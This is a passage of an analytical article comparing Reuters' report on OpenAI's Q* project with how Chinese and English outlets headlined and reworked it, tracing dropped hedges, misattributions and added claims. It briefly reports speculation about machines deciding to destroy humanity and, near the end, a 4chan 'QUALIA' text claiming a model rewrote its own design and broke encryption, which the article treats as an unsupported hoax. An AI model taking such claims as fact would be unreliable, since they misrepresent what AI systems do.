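# "Q* threatens humanity": how Chinese tech media rendered Reuters' report on OpenAI

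## Establishing what Reuters reported, and on whose word

Q* (pronounced "Q-star") is a research project at OpenAI, the San Francisco company behind ChatGPT. The public first heard of it on 22 November 2023, when the news agency Reuters reported that OpenAI researchers had warned the company's board of a discovery they said could threaten humanity. Chinese technology media reputedly ran blunter headlines, saying that Q* itself threatened humanity. Comparing the two requires knowing exactly what Reuters published, which is hard to establish because the agency reworded the story at least twice in roughly its first fourteen hours.

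OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit and restructured in 2019 to raise capital, with the non-profit's board still in charge. On Friday 17 November 2023 the board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive. OpenAI (2023) announced that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. The announcement did not mention a breakthrough or a danger. More than 700 of some 770 employees then threatened to quit, and by the early hours of Wednesday 22 November, as Gordon reported in *Sam Altman returns as OpenAI CEO* (2023), Altman was back. A later message to staff from Altman and Bret Taylor, the new chair, listed only one of the four old directors, Adam D'Angelo, on the new board. Reuters published its story on 22 November, when the board's only public explanation was still that Altman had not been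 consistently candid. Former directors have since said more about their reasons.

OpenAI's stated mission is to make sure that artificial general intelligence, or AGI, benefits everyone. The company's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *Our vision for the future of AGI*, another OpenAI page, defines it more loosely as AI systems "generally smarter than humans". Early in the evening, Reuters used roughly the looser definition and treated AGI as another name for superintelligence. By the end of the evening, its definition was close to the charter's.

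### Who vouched for what

The Reuters report, *OpenAI researchers warned board of AI breakthrough ahead of CEO ouster* (Tong, Dastin and Hu, 2023), opens with the claim that several staff researchers had written to the board about a powerful AI discovery "that they said could threaten humanity". The reporters attribute this to two people familiar with the matter.

That sentence combines claims from three parties. Reuters says that two people told it about a letter. Those two people say that the letter existed and contained a warning. The claim of danger comes only from the researchers, who said that the discovery "could" threaten humanity, not that it does.

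Reuters could not review a copy of the letter, and the researchers who supposedly wrote it did not respond. So the same two people are the only sources for both the letter's existence and its contents. Reuters describes them only as familiar with the matter and never states whether either had read the letter.

The sources disclosed little about the letter's contents. In its final text, which the Pakistani newspaper The Express Tribune carried on 24 November, Reuters reported that the researchers flagged AI's "prowess and potential danger". It added that the sources spoke "without specifying the exact safety concerns noted in the letter". The next sentence is the reporters' own background. They write that computer scientists have long discussed highly intelligent machines that might decide the destruction of humanity was in their interest. This is the most frightening line in the story, and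 someone reading quickly could easily take it for a paraphrase of the letter.

The evidence for what Q* could do is even weaker. It comes from one person, who spoke anonymously because they were not authorized to speak for the company. This person said that the model, given vast computing resources, had solved certain mathematical problems. It did so only at a grade-school level, but the results had made researchers "very optimistic" about its future. Reuters could not independently verify any of this. The claim that some at OpenAI thought Q* could be a breakthrough in the search for AGI also came from one person.

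The reporters themselves explain why solving grade-school math would matter, briefly citing unnamed AI researchers. A language model writes by statistically predicting the next word, so its answers to the same question can vary widely, whereas a math problem has one right answer. A model that reliably found that answer would seem to reason somewhat as humans do, and might be useful in scientific research. The next day, in *About that OpenAI breakthrough*, the psychologist Gary Marcus made fun of this kind of extrapolation, from schoolchildren's arithmetic this year to taking over the world the next. He allowed that OpenAI might have something real and that he did not yet know enough about Q* to judge.

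The best-sourced claim in the report is one of the least alarming. Multiple sources confirmed that OpenAI had an "AI scientist" team, formed by combining its "Code Gen" and "Math Gen" groups. One person said the team was looking for ways to improve the reasoning of existing models and eventually have them do scientific work. This detail appears only in the final text.

### Three wordings in fourteen hours

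Synthedia, a newsletter on AI, says Reuters published the report at about 3 pm Pacific time on 22 November, which was 7 am on Thursday the 23rd in Beijing. The Indian broadcaster NDTV still carries the earliest full version, from Reuters' syndicated feed. A second version followed, under a Reuters dateline of the same day. By 8.03 am in New York on the 23rd, just after 9 pm in Beijing, Hetzner (2023) had paraphrased the final version for Fortune magazine in *OpenAI staff reportedly warned the board about an AI breakthrough*. Anyone who wrote about the story in Chinese during that working day could have been using any of the three versions.

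| | Earliest text (Reuters, NDTV copy) | Middle text (Reuters, Jerusalem Post copy) | Final text (Reuters, Express Tribune copy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The letter | Researchers "sent" it to the board | Researchers "sent" it to the board | Researchers "wrote" it to the board |
| Its part in the dismissal | With the algorithm, "a catalyst that caused the board to oust Altman" | With the algorithm, "a key development ahead of the board's ouster" | With the algorithm, among "key developments before the board's ouster" |
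| Murati's message to staff | A letter about Q* "precipitated the board's actions" | She mentioned Q* and said that a letter had gone to the board | OpenAI "acknowledged" a project called Q* and a letter to the board |
| OpenAI's public response | Declined to comment | Murati told staff what media were about to report, without comment on its accuracy | Declined to comment; a spokesperson said the message alerted staff to media stories, without comment on their accuracy |
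| OpenAI's definition of AGI | AI systems "smarter than humans" | AI systems "smarter than humans" | Autonomous systems that surpass humans in most economically valuable tasks |

Reuters' revisions all made the story claim less. In the earliest text, Reuters said that the letter and the algorithm caused the dismissal, but a few lines later it described the letter as one factor in a longer list of grievances. Reuters kept the weaker claim, and the final text also names one of the other grievances, a worry about commercialising advances before understanding their consequences. The headline seems to have been softened too. The web address of Reuters' story on the site of The Star, a Malaysian newspaper, still contains the words "precipitated by letter", but the page now says only that researchers warned the board "ahead of" the ouster.

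Murati's role in the story shrank the most. In the earliest text she is the strongest witness, a named executive who tells staff that there was a letter about Q* and that it set off the board's actions. But Reuters had her words from one anonymous person. After the spokesperson gave OpenAI's account of the same message, the two accounts differed on whether she had confirmed anything or had only told colleagues what was about to be in the news.

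The small change from "sent" to "wrote" leaves open whether the letter reached the board, which the earlier verb had settled. The syndicated copies include no explanation for the change, and the final text still refers to "a letter to the board", so it would be wrong to read the change as a retraction.

Newspapers that reprinted the story also changed it. The Japan Times (2023) ran the final wording but removed Reuters' name from the opening paragraphs, so that two people "said" what they had "told Reuters" in the agency's version. It kept the warning that nobody had reviewed the letter.

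### How Q* and the threat come together

All three texts open with a "discovery" that could threaten humanity, without naming Q*. The second sentence refers to a "letter and AI algorithm". Q* first appears in the passage about Murati's message, in the fifth paragraph of the earliest text and the fourth of the later two.

In the earliest text of that passage, Murati told employees about "a letter about the AI breakthrough called Q*", which explicitly connects the letter to Q*. If the letter was about Q*, and it warned of a discovery that could threaten humanity, then Q* was the discovery. The later texts drop that phrase and join the project and the letter only with "and". In the middle one, Murati mentioned the project and said that a letter had gone to the board, and the final one has "a project called Q* and a letter to the board". Readers will still connect them, because the headline refers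 to a breakthrough and Q* is the only apparent candidate, and Reuters very probably meant them to. But after the first revision, no source in the story is reported as saying that the letter concerned Q*.

English-language outlets immediately linked the letter to Q*. Hetzner wrote that both anonymous sources claimed the letter "informed directors" of what Q* had achieved, which is more than Reuters attributed to them, and elsewhere described the letter as sent by the board rather than to it. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI board's ouster of Sam Altman followed potential AGI breakthrough* (2023) reports that the researchers "drew particular attention" to Q* in their letter. A headline that calls Q* the threat follows the earliest Reuters text quite closely but can only be inferred from the final text, and Chinese editors were in no worse position here than American ones.

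The ending of the middle and final texts strengthens the impression. On 16 November, at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit in San Francisco, Altman said that he had been in the room four times when OpenAI pushed "the veil of ignorance back", most recently in the previous couple of weeks. The middle text introduces this as a hint that AGI was in sight, the final text as a hint of "major advances". In the quoted words, Altman mentions neither AGI nor Q*. Both texts end with the board firing Altman a day later. The order of the sentences connects the remark with the dismissal, but no source in the report does.

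### The Information and The Verge

The Information, a subscription news site that covers the technology industry, also reported on Q* that evening and, by Marcus's account, published before Reuters. Understanding AI's *The real research behind the wild rumors* quotes The Information's main claims, that OpenAI had made a technical advance that would let it "develop far more powerful artificial intelligence models" and that Q* could solve mathematical problems "that it hadn't seen before". The second claim matters because a model can get a familiar problem right if the answer was in its training data.

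The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers reportedly warned internally about breakthrough AI discovery "Q-Star"* compared the reports and noted that The Information had covered Q* but not the letter. It also said that Jakub Pachocki and Szymon Sidor had reportedly built the system on earlier work by Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and one of the directors who dismissed Altman, and that a demonstration had been circulating in the company for some weeks.

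The Information also supported the existence of Q* and its ability at mathematics, though it and Reuters may have shared sources. It did not corroborate the letter. The following week, in *Why OpenAI's Breakthrough Isn't a Harbinger for Humanity-Ending AGI*, The Information's reporter Stephanie Palazzolo recalled that Reuters had suggested the discovery could "threaten humanity" and called her own publication's article "a tad more circumspect".

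The Verge's *A recent OpenAI breakthrough on the path to AGI* (2023) directly challenged Reuters' report. A person familiar with the matter told the site that the board had never received a letter about such a breakthrough, and that the company's research progress had played no part in the firing. OpenAI spokesperson Lindsey Held Bolton told The Verge that "Mira told employees what the media reports were about" without commenting on their accuracy.

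The Verge wrote that Bolton "refuted" the notion that Murati had blamed the letter for the board's actions. The word is too strong for a bare denial, and it could mislead readers about what Bolton denied. Her statement was about Murati's message. She did not say that there was no letter, or that Q* was harmless or imaginary. Only the other source denied the letter, and 9to5Mac pointed out at the time that this was "just one person". Two anonymous people against one is not much of a basis for deciding anything. SiliconANGLE sensibly wrote on the afternoon of the 23rd that it was unclear whether anyone had written such a document.

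The two accounts are also partly compatible. The opening sentence of Reuters' final version and The Verge's denial can both be true if researchers wrote a letter that never reached the directors. But the accounts contradict each other on the dismissal. Reuters' sources said the letter was one of the board's reasons for it, while The Verge's source said that research had nothing to do with it.

| Claim | Who vouched for it | Disputed within a day? |
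|---|---|---|
| Researchers wrote the board a letter of warning | Two anonymous people; Reuters could not review the letter | In part: The Verge's source said the board never received one |
| The discovery could threaten humanity | The researchers, as the same two people relayed it, with no danger specified | Nobody at OpenAI addressed it; Marcus was sceptical |
| The letter was about Q* | Murati, as one anonymous person relayed it, in the earliest text only | Indirectly: OpenAI said Murati had not commented on the reports' accuracy, and Reuters dropped the phrase |
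| The letter was one factor in Altman's dismissal | Two anonymous people | Yes, by The Verge's source |
| OpenAI had a project called Q* | One anonymous person's account of Murati's message; The Information's own report | No |
| Q* solved grade-school mathematics | One anonymous person, whom Reuters could not verify; The Information reported a similar ability | No |
| Some at OpenAI thought Q* could be a breakthrough towards AGI | One anonymous person | Not that they thought so; Marcus doubted that they were right |
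| OpenAI had an "AI scientist" team | Multiple anonymous sources | No |

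## Comparing the Chinese headlines with the report

量子位 (QbitAI), 机器之心 (Synced) and 新智元 (AI Era) are three of the best-known Chinese outlets for AI news. 量子位 covers AI and related fields such as self-driving cars, chips and biomedicine. According to Telum Media's *Editorial team updates at QbitAI (Beijing)*, it has more than five million subscribers, most of whom work in technology. 机器之心 writes about research papers and the AI industry for technically minded readers, and its English edition is called Synced. 新智元 covers similar topics for similar readers, largely through its public account on the messaging app WeChat, which sends articles to subscribers within the app.

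All three rework foreign news, though no one seems to have counted how much. AI Adoption Hub's *量子位 (QbitAI)*, a short directory entry, describes readers who want a Chinese synthesis of news that often appears first in English. AI在线's *应用*, an aggregator page, lists two 量子位 items from the same 15 minutes in July 2025. One is about a desktop robot from the American company Hugging Face, and the other came from a team at Tsinghua University in Beijing. The Reuters story was an English-language exclusive about a Californian company, so outlets like these could only rework it.

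Searches for the three outlets' coverage of Q* from late November 2023 found nothing, even when extended to copies on the news sites 36氪 and 澎湃 and the programmers' site CSDN. The searches reach few mainland Chinese pages, so the outlets may well have covered the story, but there is no evidence here that any of them ran a headline saying that Q* threatens humanity. The searches did find two Chinese articles by others, one excitable and one sober.

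### Five questions and a two-character word

Five questions make it possible to compare a headline with the Reuters report:

1. Is there a named source?
2. Is the researchers' opinion still an opinion?
3. Is the hedge still there, the word that makes the danger possible and not certain?
4. Is Q* the subject of "threatens"?
5. Is there any mention of the dispute over the letter?

Reuters' final headline reports that researchers warned the board of a breakthrough, ends with "sources say", and doesn't mention a threat to humanity. The threat appears in the first sentence of the story, qualified by "they said" and "could".

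The hedge is easy to lose in Chinese. A normal translation of "could threaten humanity" is 可能威胁人类, in which 可能 means "may". Because Chinese verbs do not change form, an editor who deletes 可能 from Q*可能威胁人类 ("Q* may threaten humanity") is left with a complete and natural sentence, Q*威胁人类 ("Q* threatens humanity"). An editor making the same cut in English would also have to change "threaten" to "threatens".

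The attribution is just as easy to lose, because a single character, 称 ("say" or "state"), can mark a whole claim as somebody's words. Without 称 and 可能 ("may"), a headline presents some researchers' fear about Q*, which Reuters heard about from two people, as fact.

### A headline about superintelligence

The more sensational article comes from an account named 日知而智, apparently a form of self-media (自媒体), the Chinese term for accounts that individuals or small firms run on platforms such as WeChat. *AI技术突破! Q-Star,超级人工智能近在咫尺!* ("AI technology breakthrough! Q-Star, super artificial intelligence is close at hand!") translates the whole Reuters report and adds a commentary (日知而智, 2023). A copy appeared on a forum for Chinese speakers in Germany on 25 November.

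The headline from 日知而智 omits the source, the researchers, the disputed letter and any hedging. It also omits the threat. Reuters' sources described a warning, but 日知而智 presented it as thrilling news. If this was typical of Chinese self-media, critics usually complain about the wrong exaggeration, but one account is not enough to show what was typical.

The article opens with the drama of Altman's return and notes that nobody at OpenAI had explained why Ilya Sutskever voted to remove him. It then offers the Reuters report 给大家乐呵乐呵, "to give everyone a laugh", and reproduces the final version of Reuters' text, alternating English and Chinese paragraph by paragraph.

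Below the headline, the Chinese text keeps nearly all the information in Reuters' English report, including almost every caveat. It includes the attribution to two people familiar with the matter, the word 可能 ("may"), and Reuters' admissions that it could not review the letter or verify what Q* could do. It also includes the detail that Q*'s mathematics was at the level of grade-school pupils.

The translation looks like unedited machine output. Reuters wrote of "commercializing advances", meaning technical progress, but the Chinese version translates "advances" as 预付款 (prepayments). Reuters also wrote that Altman "teased" that progress was in sight, which the Chinese version translates as 开玩笑 (joked).

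Two of the translation errors affect the evidence. In the crucial first sentence, the Chinese renders Reuters' "they said" as 他们称 and puts it directly after the verb for "warn". The result, 警告他们称可能威胁人类, can be read as "warned them, saying it may threaten humanity", which makes "they" the directors who received the warning. The claim is still presented as a reported opinion and still hedged. The error in the passage about Mira Murati's message to staff is more serious. Reuters reported that OpenAI acknowledged both a project and a letter to the board. In the Chinese, OpenAI acknowledged the project "and wrote a letter to the board", which makes the company the author of the warning.

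The word "superintelligence" in 日知而智's headline does not appear in the Reuters text that the account translated. Reuters' earlier wording did contain it, and a user of OpenAI's forum quoted that wording in *What is Q*?*. But the commentary after the translation shows that 日知而智 arrived at the word differently.

The commentary starts from The Information's reporting that a breakthrough by Sutskever had let OpenAI get around the shortage of high-quality training data by using computer-generated data. In 2021 he had also started GPT-Zero, a project inspired by AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned board games by playing against itself. 日知而智 takes this to mean that GPT has learned everything on the internet and now creates its own learning material. It compares this with Newton, who invented calculus when his work on gravity needed it, and then with a grown child who no longer depends on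 its parents. It concludes that such a system already counts as 拥有轻微意识的超级人工智能, a "super artificial intelligence with slight consciousness".

The reporting supports only the start of that chain. Generated data makes up for a shortage of text. People still have to decide what to generate and what to train on, and the method doesn't imply that the model is conscious. The headline also calls superintelligence "close at hand", while the commentary near the end of the article says it has already arrived.

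In its last line, 日知而智 takes back much of this, explaining that the article combines reports from various outlets, which readers should not entirely believe (不能全信) or worry about. The warning is fair but would have been more useful at the top.

### A sober headline and a looser text

On the same day, Deutsche Welle, Germany's international broadcaster, published a Chinese article headlined *两大AI流派角力* (2023), "Two major schools of AI wrestle", followed by the question 如何对待人工智能的发展？ ("how to treat the development of artificial intelligence?"). Neither Q* nor any threat appears in the headline.

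The article presents the OpenAI affair as a conflict over caution. People like Altman want to release new systems because they consider public use the only proper test, while others want thorough laboratory testing first. Connor Leahy, head of the AI company Conjecture, argues for caution and asks whether AI is just another product, like social media or cryptocurrency, or something that could surpass humans and escape their control.

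DW handles the key sentence well. It attributes the warning to two people who spoke to Reuters, makes clear that the developers gave it in their letter, and writes that the development 将可能对人类构成威胁, "will possibly pose a threat to humanity". The word 可能 ("possibly") matters even more here than in 可能威胁人类 ("may threaten humanity"), because without it 将 ("will") would make the sentence a prediction.

Elsewhere DW was less careful. In the summary under the headline, it wrote that OpenAI may (有可能) already have developed AGI that surpasses humans. Even with the hedge, this is a stronger claim than Reuters made, which was only that some people at OpenAI believed Q* could be a breakthrough in the search for AGI. In the body of the article DW dropped that "could" as well, writing that some employees believe the progress on Q* represents a breakthrough. A subheading reads 对「Q*」的恐惧, "Fear of 'Q*'". DW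 also turned the board's long list of grievances into a list of 不当行为, "improper conduct", which makes little sense because the letter is one of the items.

DW's omissions matter more. The article never mentions mathematics, so readers cannot know that the feared system was reportedly doing grade-school math. It also doesn't mention that Reuters had not seen the letter, or that The Verge's source had denied that the board received one. DW's headline is far better than 日知而智's, but 日知而智's clumsy full translation gives readers more to judge the story by than DW's fluent summary does.

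| Question | 日知而智, headline | 日知而智, article | DW, headline | DW, article |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named source? | No | Yes, Reuters | No | Yes, Reuters |
| Opinion still an opinion? | No researchers appear | Yes, though "they" is ambiguous | No claim of danger | Yes |
| Hedge still there? | No | Yes | Nothing to hedge | Yes for the threat, no for the AGI breakthrough |
| Q* the subject of "threatens"? | No | No | No | No, but a subheading refers to fear of Q* |
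| Dispute over the letter? | No | No, only that Reuters could not review it | No | No |

The story also comes up briefly in a post on 即刻 (Jike), a Chinese social app. The user 罗锴 introduced a talk by Altman by saying that Q* 或许有望 ("may perhaps be expected") to solve difficult mathematical problems. The post has no headline to compare with the report. Its claim is heavily hedged, but it calls the problems difficult, while Reuters' source described grade-school mathematics.

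### English headlines under the same test

Some English-language editors, who did not have to translate Reuters' report, kept its "could". The headline on Hetzner's article for Fortune describes staff who "reportedly warned the board about an AI breakthrough that could threaten humanity", which also attributes the warning to them. In the text, Hetzner doubled the hedge to "could potentially". The article does not mention the denial of the letter, although it appeared early on the morning after Reuters' story.

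Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI is reportedly close to an AI breakthrough that could 'threaten humanity'* also keeps the hedge, "reportedly", but omits the researchers, so only the quotation marks suggest that the phrase is someone else's. "Close to" is odd, since Reuters described a discovery that researchers had already made. The article's first sentence connects the warning directly to Q*, "a potentially dangerous AI discovery". Further down, the article says that OpenAI acknowledged the letter's existence, and it doesn't mention anyone disputing this.

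The worst of these headlines is in English: IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Fired Sam Altman To Stop Him From Releasing Human-Threatening AI Model*, where the only attribution is the word "Report" at the end. It turns Reuters' "could threaten" into an adjective, which removes the doubt, and attributes to the board a motive that Reuters never reported. The article restores "could" but changes grade-school mathematics to high-school mathematics. It also says the researchers told the board that AGI could decide to destroy humanity, a line that Reuters' reporters had included only as background. The site later published a correction of sorts, headlined *OpenAI Board Didn't Receive A Letter About Q*.

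PJ Media's *OpenAI Breakthrough That Threatens Humanity May Have Led to Altman's Firing* (2023) loses the hedge more subtly. (This title comes from the page's web address and may differ slightly from the printed one.) The headline applies "may" to the firing and states as fact that the breakthrough threatens humanity. The article itself correctly describes a discovery with "the potential to" threaten humanity. A Chinese headline can lose the hedge in the same way, since 威胁人类的突破 means "a breakthrough that threatens humanity", and a 可能 ("may") later in the sentence would not soften it.

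Other outlets emphasized different things. RBC-Ukraine's *Threat to humanity* opens with those words, unqualified, and mentions the OpenAI staff who gave the warning only after the colon. Cyber Daily's *OpenAI fired Altman for silence on superhuman AI* (2023) has neither a source nor a hedge, and Tom's Guide's *OpenAI's 'superintelligent' AI leap nearly caused the company to collapse* is the closest English headline to 日知而智's. Android Authority's *OpenAI reportedly made a potentially scary AI breakthrough* (2023) is heavily hedged, with both "reportedly" and "potentially". The Decoder wrote that researchers had "reportedly" warned about "Q-Star" and, unusually, reported The Verge's denial near the top of its article.

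| Headline | Source? | Opinion still an opinion? | Hedge on the danger? | Q* the subject of "threatens"? | Dispute? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hetzner (Fortune) | "Reportedly" | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Tom's Hardware | "Reportedly" | Only through quotation marks | Yes | No | No |
| IBTimes UK, first article | "Report" | No | No | Nearly: "Human-Threatening AI Model" | No |
| IBTimes UK, follow-up | "Report" | No danger mentioned | No danger mentioned | No | Yes |
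| PJ Media | No | No | No, only on the firing | Nearly: "Breakthrough That Threatens Humanity" | No |
| RBC-Ukraine | OpenAI staff | Partly | No | No | No |
| Cyber Daily | No | No danger mentioned | No danger mentioned | No | No |
| Tom's Guide | No | No danger mentioned | No danger mentioned | No | No |
| Android Authority | "Reportedly" | No | Yes | No | No |
| The Decoder | "Reportedly" | Yes | No danger mentioned | No | No |

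None of these headlines, in either language, has Q* as the subject of "threatens", and the two that come closest are from a British and an American site. The collection is small and has far more English headlines than Chinese ones, so it cannot show that Chinese editors were more careful. It does show that the hedge could be lost without translation. Journalists noticed this at the time. TechCrunch's *Contrary to reports, OpenAI probably isn't building humanity-threatening AI* opens by remarking that recent headlines might lead readers to think OpenAI had invented such an AI.

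### The case for the headline writers

Reuters put "threaten humanity" in its first sentence. News agencies put the most important fact of a story there, and editors elsewhere base their headlines on it. An editor who chose a headline about a staffing dispute or grade-school arithmetic instead would have been second-guessing Reuters without having reported the story themselves.

Any editors in Beijing who oversimplified the story were not unusual, because English-language headlines did so too. Reuters' own early headline had no "sources say" or other hedge. DealStreetAsia's syndicated copy still carries it in full: *Sam Altman's ouster at OpenAI precipitated by letter to board*. The Pakistani paper that carried Reuters' final text added a subheading saying that workers told the board of "a threatening AI discovery", and placed this after the dismissal instead of before it.

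They could also argue that Q* is a convenient name, since it is only two characters long and "a powerful artificial intelligence discovery" takes up most of a line. Reuters' earliest text also reported that Murati had connected the letter to Q*.

This defends the phrase, but it does not excuse dropping "could". Lack of space is a poor reason, because Chinese headline writers can use the single character 或 instead of 可能 to mean "may". An invented headline such as 研究人员称Q*或威胁人类, "Researchers say Q* may threaten humanity", is only six characters longer than the unhedged version and restores both the attribution and the uncertainty.

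Leaving out the dispute is easier to forgive at first, because The Verge's denial rested on one anonymous person and came out while Chinese newsrooms were already working on the story. That excuse was weaker by Saturday the 25th, when DW published its article.

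## Tracing the spread and what was added

By the time DW published its article on 25 November, Chinese writers had several versions of the Reuters story to work from. Synthedia gives the time of the Reuters report as 3 pm Pacific time, but it probably appeared a little later, because The Information was apparently first and its article seems to have gone up at 3.37 pm. HuffPost places the Reuters report on "Wednesday night". Reuters changed its wording soon afterwards. A summary on Slashdot, an American news forum for programmers, quotes the second version, and the summary's web address contains the time 01:30 on 23 November. If that is universal time, which seems likely, it was 9.30 am in Beijing. Reuters had therefore dropped its claim that the letter caused the dismissal by about the time Chinese offices opened.

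The first wording survived in copies such as NDTV's. Copies mattered more in China because the authorities have blocked Reuters' website there since 2015. A writer in Beijing had to either use software to get around the block or rely on someone else's copy, which might be out of date.

Reuters' changes to its report make the story easier to trace. If a Chinese text shares a detail with only one version, such as the final definition of AGI or Murati blaming the letter, the text probably derives from that version, perhaps through other articles.

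The earliest Chinese text found so far is a Jike post by 罗锴, and the post's ID number suggests a date of about 24 November. He describes Q* as 内部爆出, roughly "leaked from inside". Other texts are harder to date. *What Is the Mysterious Q\* Model and Could It Redefine AI?*, from the Chinese software developers' site 21CTO, says the leak happened "last week". *Threatening Human Existence?*, a post on the share-trading app Moomoo, has no date but treats the drama at OpenAI as probably over. Two more texts come from the following year. One is a copy of the Chinese Wikipedia entry *Q*, and the other is a report in the state-run newspaper Global Times by 李 (2024), *外媒:OpenAI“草莓”项目曝光,提升AI推理* ("Foreign media: OpenAI's 'Strawberry' project exposed, improving AI reasoning").

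| Text | Date | Basis for the date | Link to Reuters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 罗锴 | About 24 November 2023 | Inferred from the post's ID | Inferred |
| 日知而智 | By 25 November 2023 | Copy on a forum in Germany | Documented: translates the final text |
| DW | 25 November 2023 | Publication date | Documented: names Reuters, but uses the earlier definition of AGI |
| 21CTO | Probably late November or early December 2023 | Inferred from "last week" | Inferred: resembles the final definition of AGI |
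| Moomoo | Probably after 22 November 2023 | Inferred from its opening sentence | Inferred: resembles the first text on Murati |
| 李 | 16 July 2024 | Page timestamp | Inferred for Q*: cites only "several foreign media" |
| Wikipedia | By November 2024 | Date of the copy | Documented: cites the final text |

The largest gap is WeChat, where sharing was probably heaviest. Search engines outside the app find few articles from its public accounts, authors delete old posts, and the platform closes accounts. There is also no read count for any of these Chinese texts. The Jike group in which 罗锴 posted lists 101,275 members, but his post may have reached far fewer people.

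### The closest match to the reputed headline

Moomoo belongs to Futu, a Hong Kong broker, and the post is tagged with Microsoft shares. The post's full headline is "Threatening Human Existence? ! What Exactly is OpenAI's Mysterious Breakthrough 'Q*'?" The English looks like a machine translation from Chinese, since it calls Altman "Oatman", apparently a garbled version of 奥特曼, the usual Chinese form of his name. If it is a translation, the original headline may well have begun with 威胁人类 ("threatening humanity").

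Of the headlines here with a Chinese origin, this one is the closest to "Q* threatens humanity". It has no source, no researchers and no "may", so it fails most of the five-question test. Its only hedge is the question mark, which leaves open whether Q* is a threat, but readers cannot tell who raised the possibility.

The post also changes what Murati said, claiming she told employees in an "internal letter" that Q* was one reason for the board's dissatisfaction with Altman. It seems to have merged her message, as Reuters first reported it, with the anonymous sources' remark about a longer list of grievances. This version omits the researchers' letter and attributes to a named executive the claim that the project itself was a grievance.

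### How the letter acquired a description

The most consequential addition is in 21CTO's article, which says that an internal letter described Q* as a "super-human autonomous system" and that this may have contributed to Altman's removal. Reuters had not seen the letter, so a quotation from it would have been significant new reporting.

The phrase "super-human autonomous system" is almost certainly a shortened form of OpenAI's definition of AGI. Reuters' final text gives that definition as "autonomous systems that surpass humans in most economically valuable tasks", shortly after the passage on Q* and the letter. The earlier definition, "smarter than humans", does not contain the word "autonomous".

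The "internal letter" may be a mix-up too. Chinese business journalists commonly call a message to all staff a 内部信 ("internal letter"), and the Moomoo post uses the English equivalent for Murati's message. Someone summarising Reuters could easily have confused her message with the researchers' letter and then attached the definition of AGI to it. That would explain the sentence without a new source inside OpenAI.

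Reuters gave the definition as background, to explain what OpenAI hopes to build one day. 21CTO's version presents it as a description of something OpenAI already has, apparently in the words of OpenAI's staff, and omits the limit to economically valuable tasks.

21CTO may not have made the mistake. The English text is on BestHub, which says it "distilled and summarized" the article from source material and requires a login to see the link to the original. The mistake could have arisen when BestHub condensed a more careful Chinese sentence.

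The rest of the article is mostly speculation by named people. Charles Higgins and Sophia Kalanovska, founders of the AI startup Tromero, discuss whether Q* could reason logically, which language models then did poorly. The article also repeats a popular guess that the name combines Q-learning, a method of learning by trial and error which actions lead to rewards, with A*, an algorithm for finding the shortest path. Xu Huazhe, a professor at Tsinghua University, has a simpler explanation. In the mathematics of trial-and-error learning, Q stands for the value of an action and the star marks the best possible value.

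Xu also speculates that OpenAI may have given the model near-human or superhuman problem-solving ability by building a mathematical or logical puzzle into it. Reuters' source had described grade-school mathematics. The science-fiction writer Chen Qiufan suggests that Q* might generate its own training data, and the article also reports an argument that this could lead to long-term memory and self-awareness. 日知而智 had made a similar leap. Both probably started from The Information's report about computer-generated data, although one could have drawn on the other.

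### The QUALIA text

The most extravagant claim about Q* came from 4chan, an anonymous American message board. Someone there posted what looked like a partly redacted internal document about a model called QUALIA, apparently just after midnight Pacific time on 23 November, about eight hours after the name Q* became public.

WinBuzzer's *Is OpenAI’s Q* AI Model a Threat to Humanity?*, published on 24 November, summarises the document. The model could supposedly reflect on its own choices, apply lessons from one game to another and suggest changes to its own architecture. Without the key, it had also supposedly read a message encrypted with AES-192, a version of the encryption standard that the US government adopted in 2001.

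Nothing supports this. Reuters' sources were anonymous to readers, but the reporters knew who they were. Nobody has vouched for whoever wrote the QUALIA text. According to WinBuzzer, the researchers in the document were unsure how the model had broken the encryption, which leaves cryptographers very little to check. The document mentions a real name, Tundra, but that had been public since 2014, when the press published leaked US National Security Agency files describing it as a student project on code-breaking. A hoaxer could have found it with a search engine.

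WinBuzzer told readers to take the document "with a truckload of salt" and said that most people thought a troll had written it. In the document's favour, it noted that Meta's Llama model had also leaked on 4chan. The comparison is weak, because people could download and run Llama, whereas the QUALIA leak consisted only of text. WinBuzzer also put the warning well below a list of Q*'s supposed abilities, including breaking encryption. Today in the Markets covered the claim better, under the heading "OpenAI's Q* breaks encryption, says some guy on 4chan", and answered "Probably not" to the question of whether the model had really done so.

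The only trace found of the claim reaching Chinese readers is on a Chinese programmers' forum, where a user pasted WinBuzzer's list into a discussion in English. The excerpt included the encryption claim and the word "rumored" but left out the later passage about 4chan and the troll. The user told someone who had reacted strongly not to take it so seriously, because it was 思想实验而已, "only a thought experiment". Searches found no article by a Chinese news outlet or self-media account that repeated the claim.

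### The encyclopedia entry and the missing denial

The Chinese Wikipedia entry is short and more careful about Q* than about the letter. It calls Q* 傳聞中的 ("rumoured") but states as fact that some employees warned the board that Q* may (可能) signal the imminent arrival of AGI. It does not mention a threat to humanity.

The Daily Omnivore's *Q* (2023), a blog post from 30 November, has nearly the same sentences in English. There, Q* is an "alleged internal project" and employees "reportedly raised concerns" with the board. So the two texts probably share an English source, perhaps Wikipedia's English entry. If they do, the Chinese editor kept "alleged" and dropped "reportedly", though the source may have changed in the meantime.

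The next sentence in the Chinese entry says that, according to some sources, it was precisely this letter (正是這封警告信) that led the board to dismiss Altman. An editor has rightly marked "some sources" as needing clarification. The footnote cites The Information's article, which, as The Decoder noted, did not cover the letter.

The entry then reports The Verge's denial and copies its overstatement about OpenAI's spokesperson, translating "refuted" as 駁斥, but a reader still gets both sides within two paragraphs. The footnote for the denial has an access date of 23 November 2023. Translators often copy footnotes along with their dates, so this doesn't show when someone added the denial to the Chinese text.

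None of the Chinese news or self-media articles examined here is known to have carried the denial, then or later. 日知而智 and DW left it out on 25 November, and the English version of 21CTO's article also omits it. Wikipedia could do little to fill the gap on the mainland, where the authorities have blocked it since 2019.

Nearly eight months later, the Global Times was still repeating the alarm in a stronger form than Reuters' final text. 李 wrote that, according to several foreign media outlets, Strawberry was formerly called Q* and was precisely the reason (正是……原因) for the "palace intrigue" at OpenAI and Altman's sudden dismissal. This attribution is too vague for readers to check. 李 presents the project as the whole cause of the dismissal and does not mention that anyone had disputed this.

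### Rules and incentives

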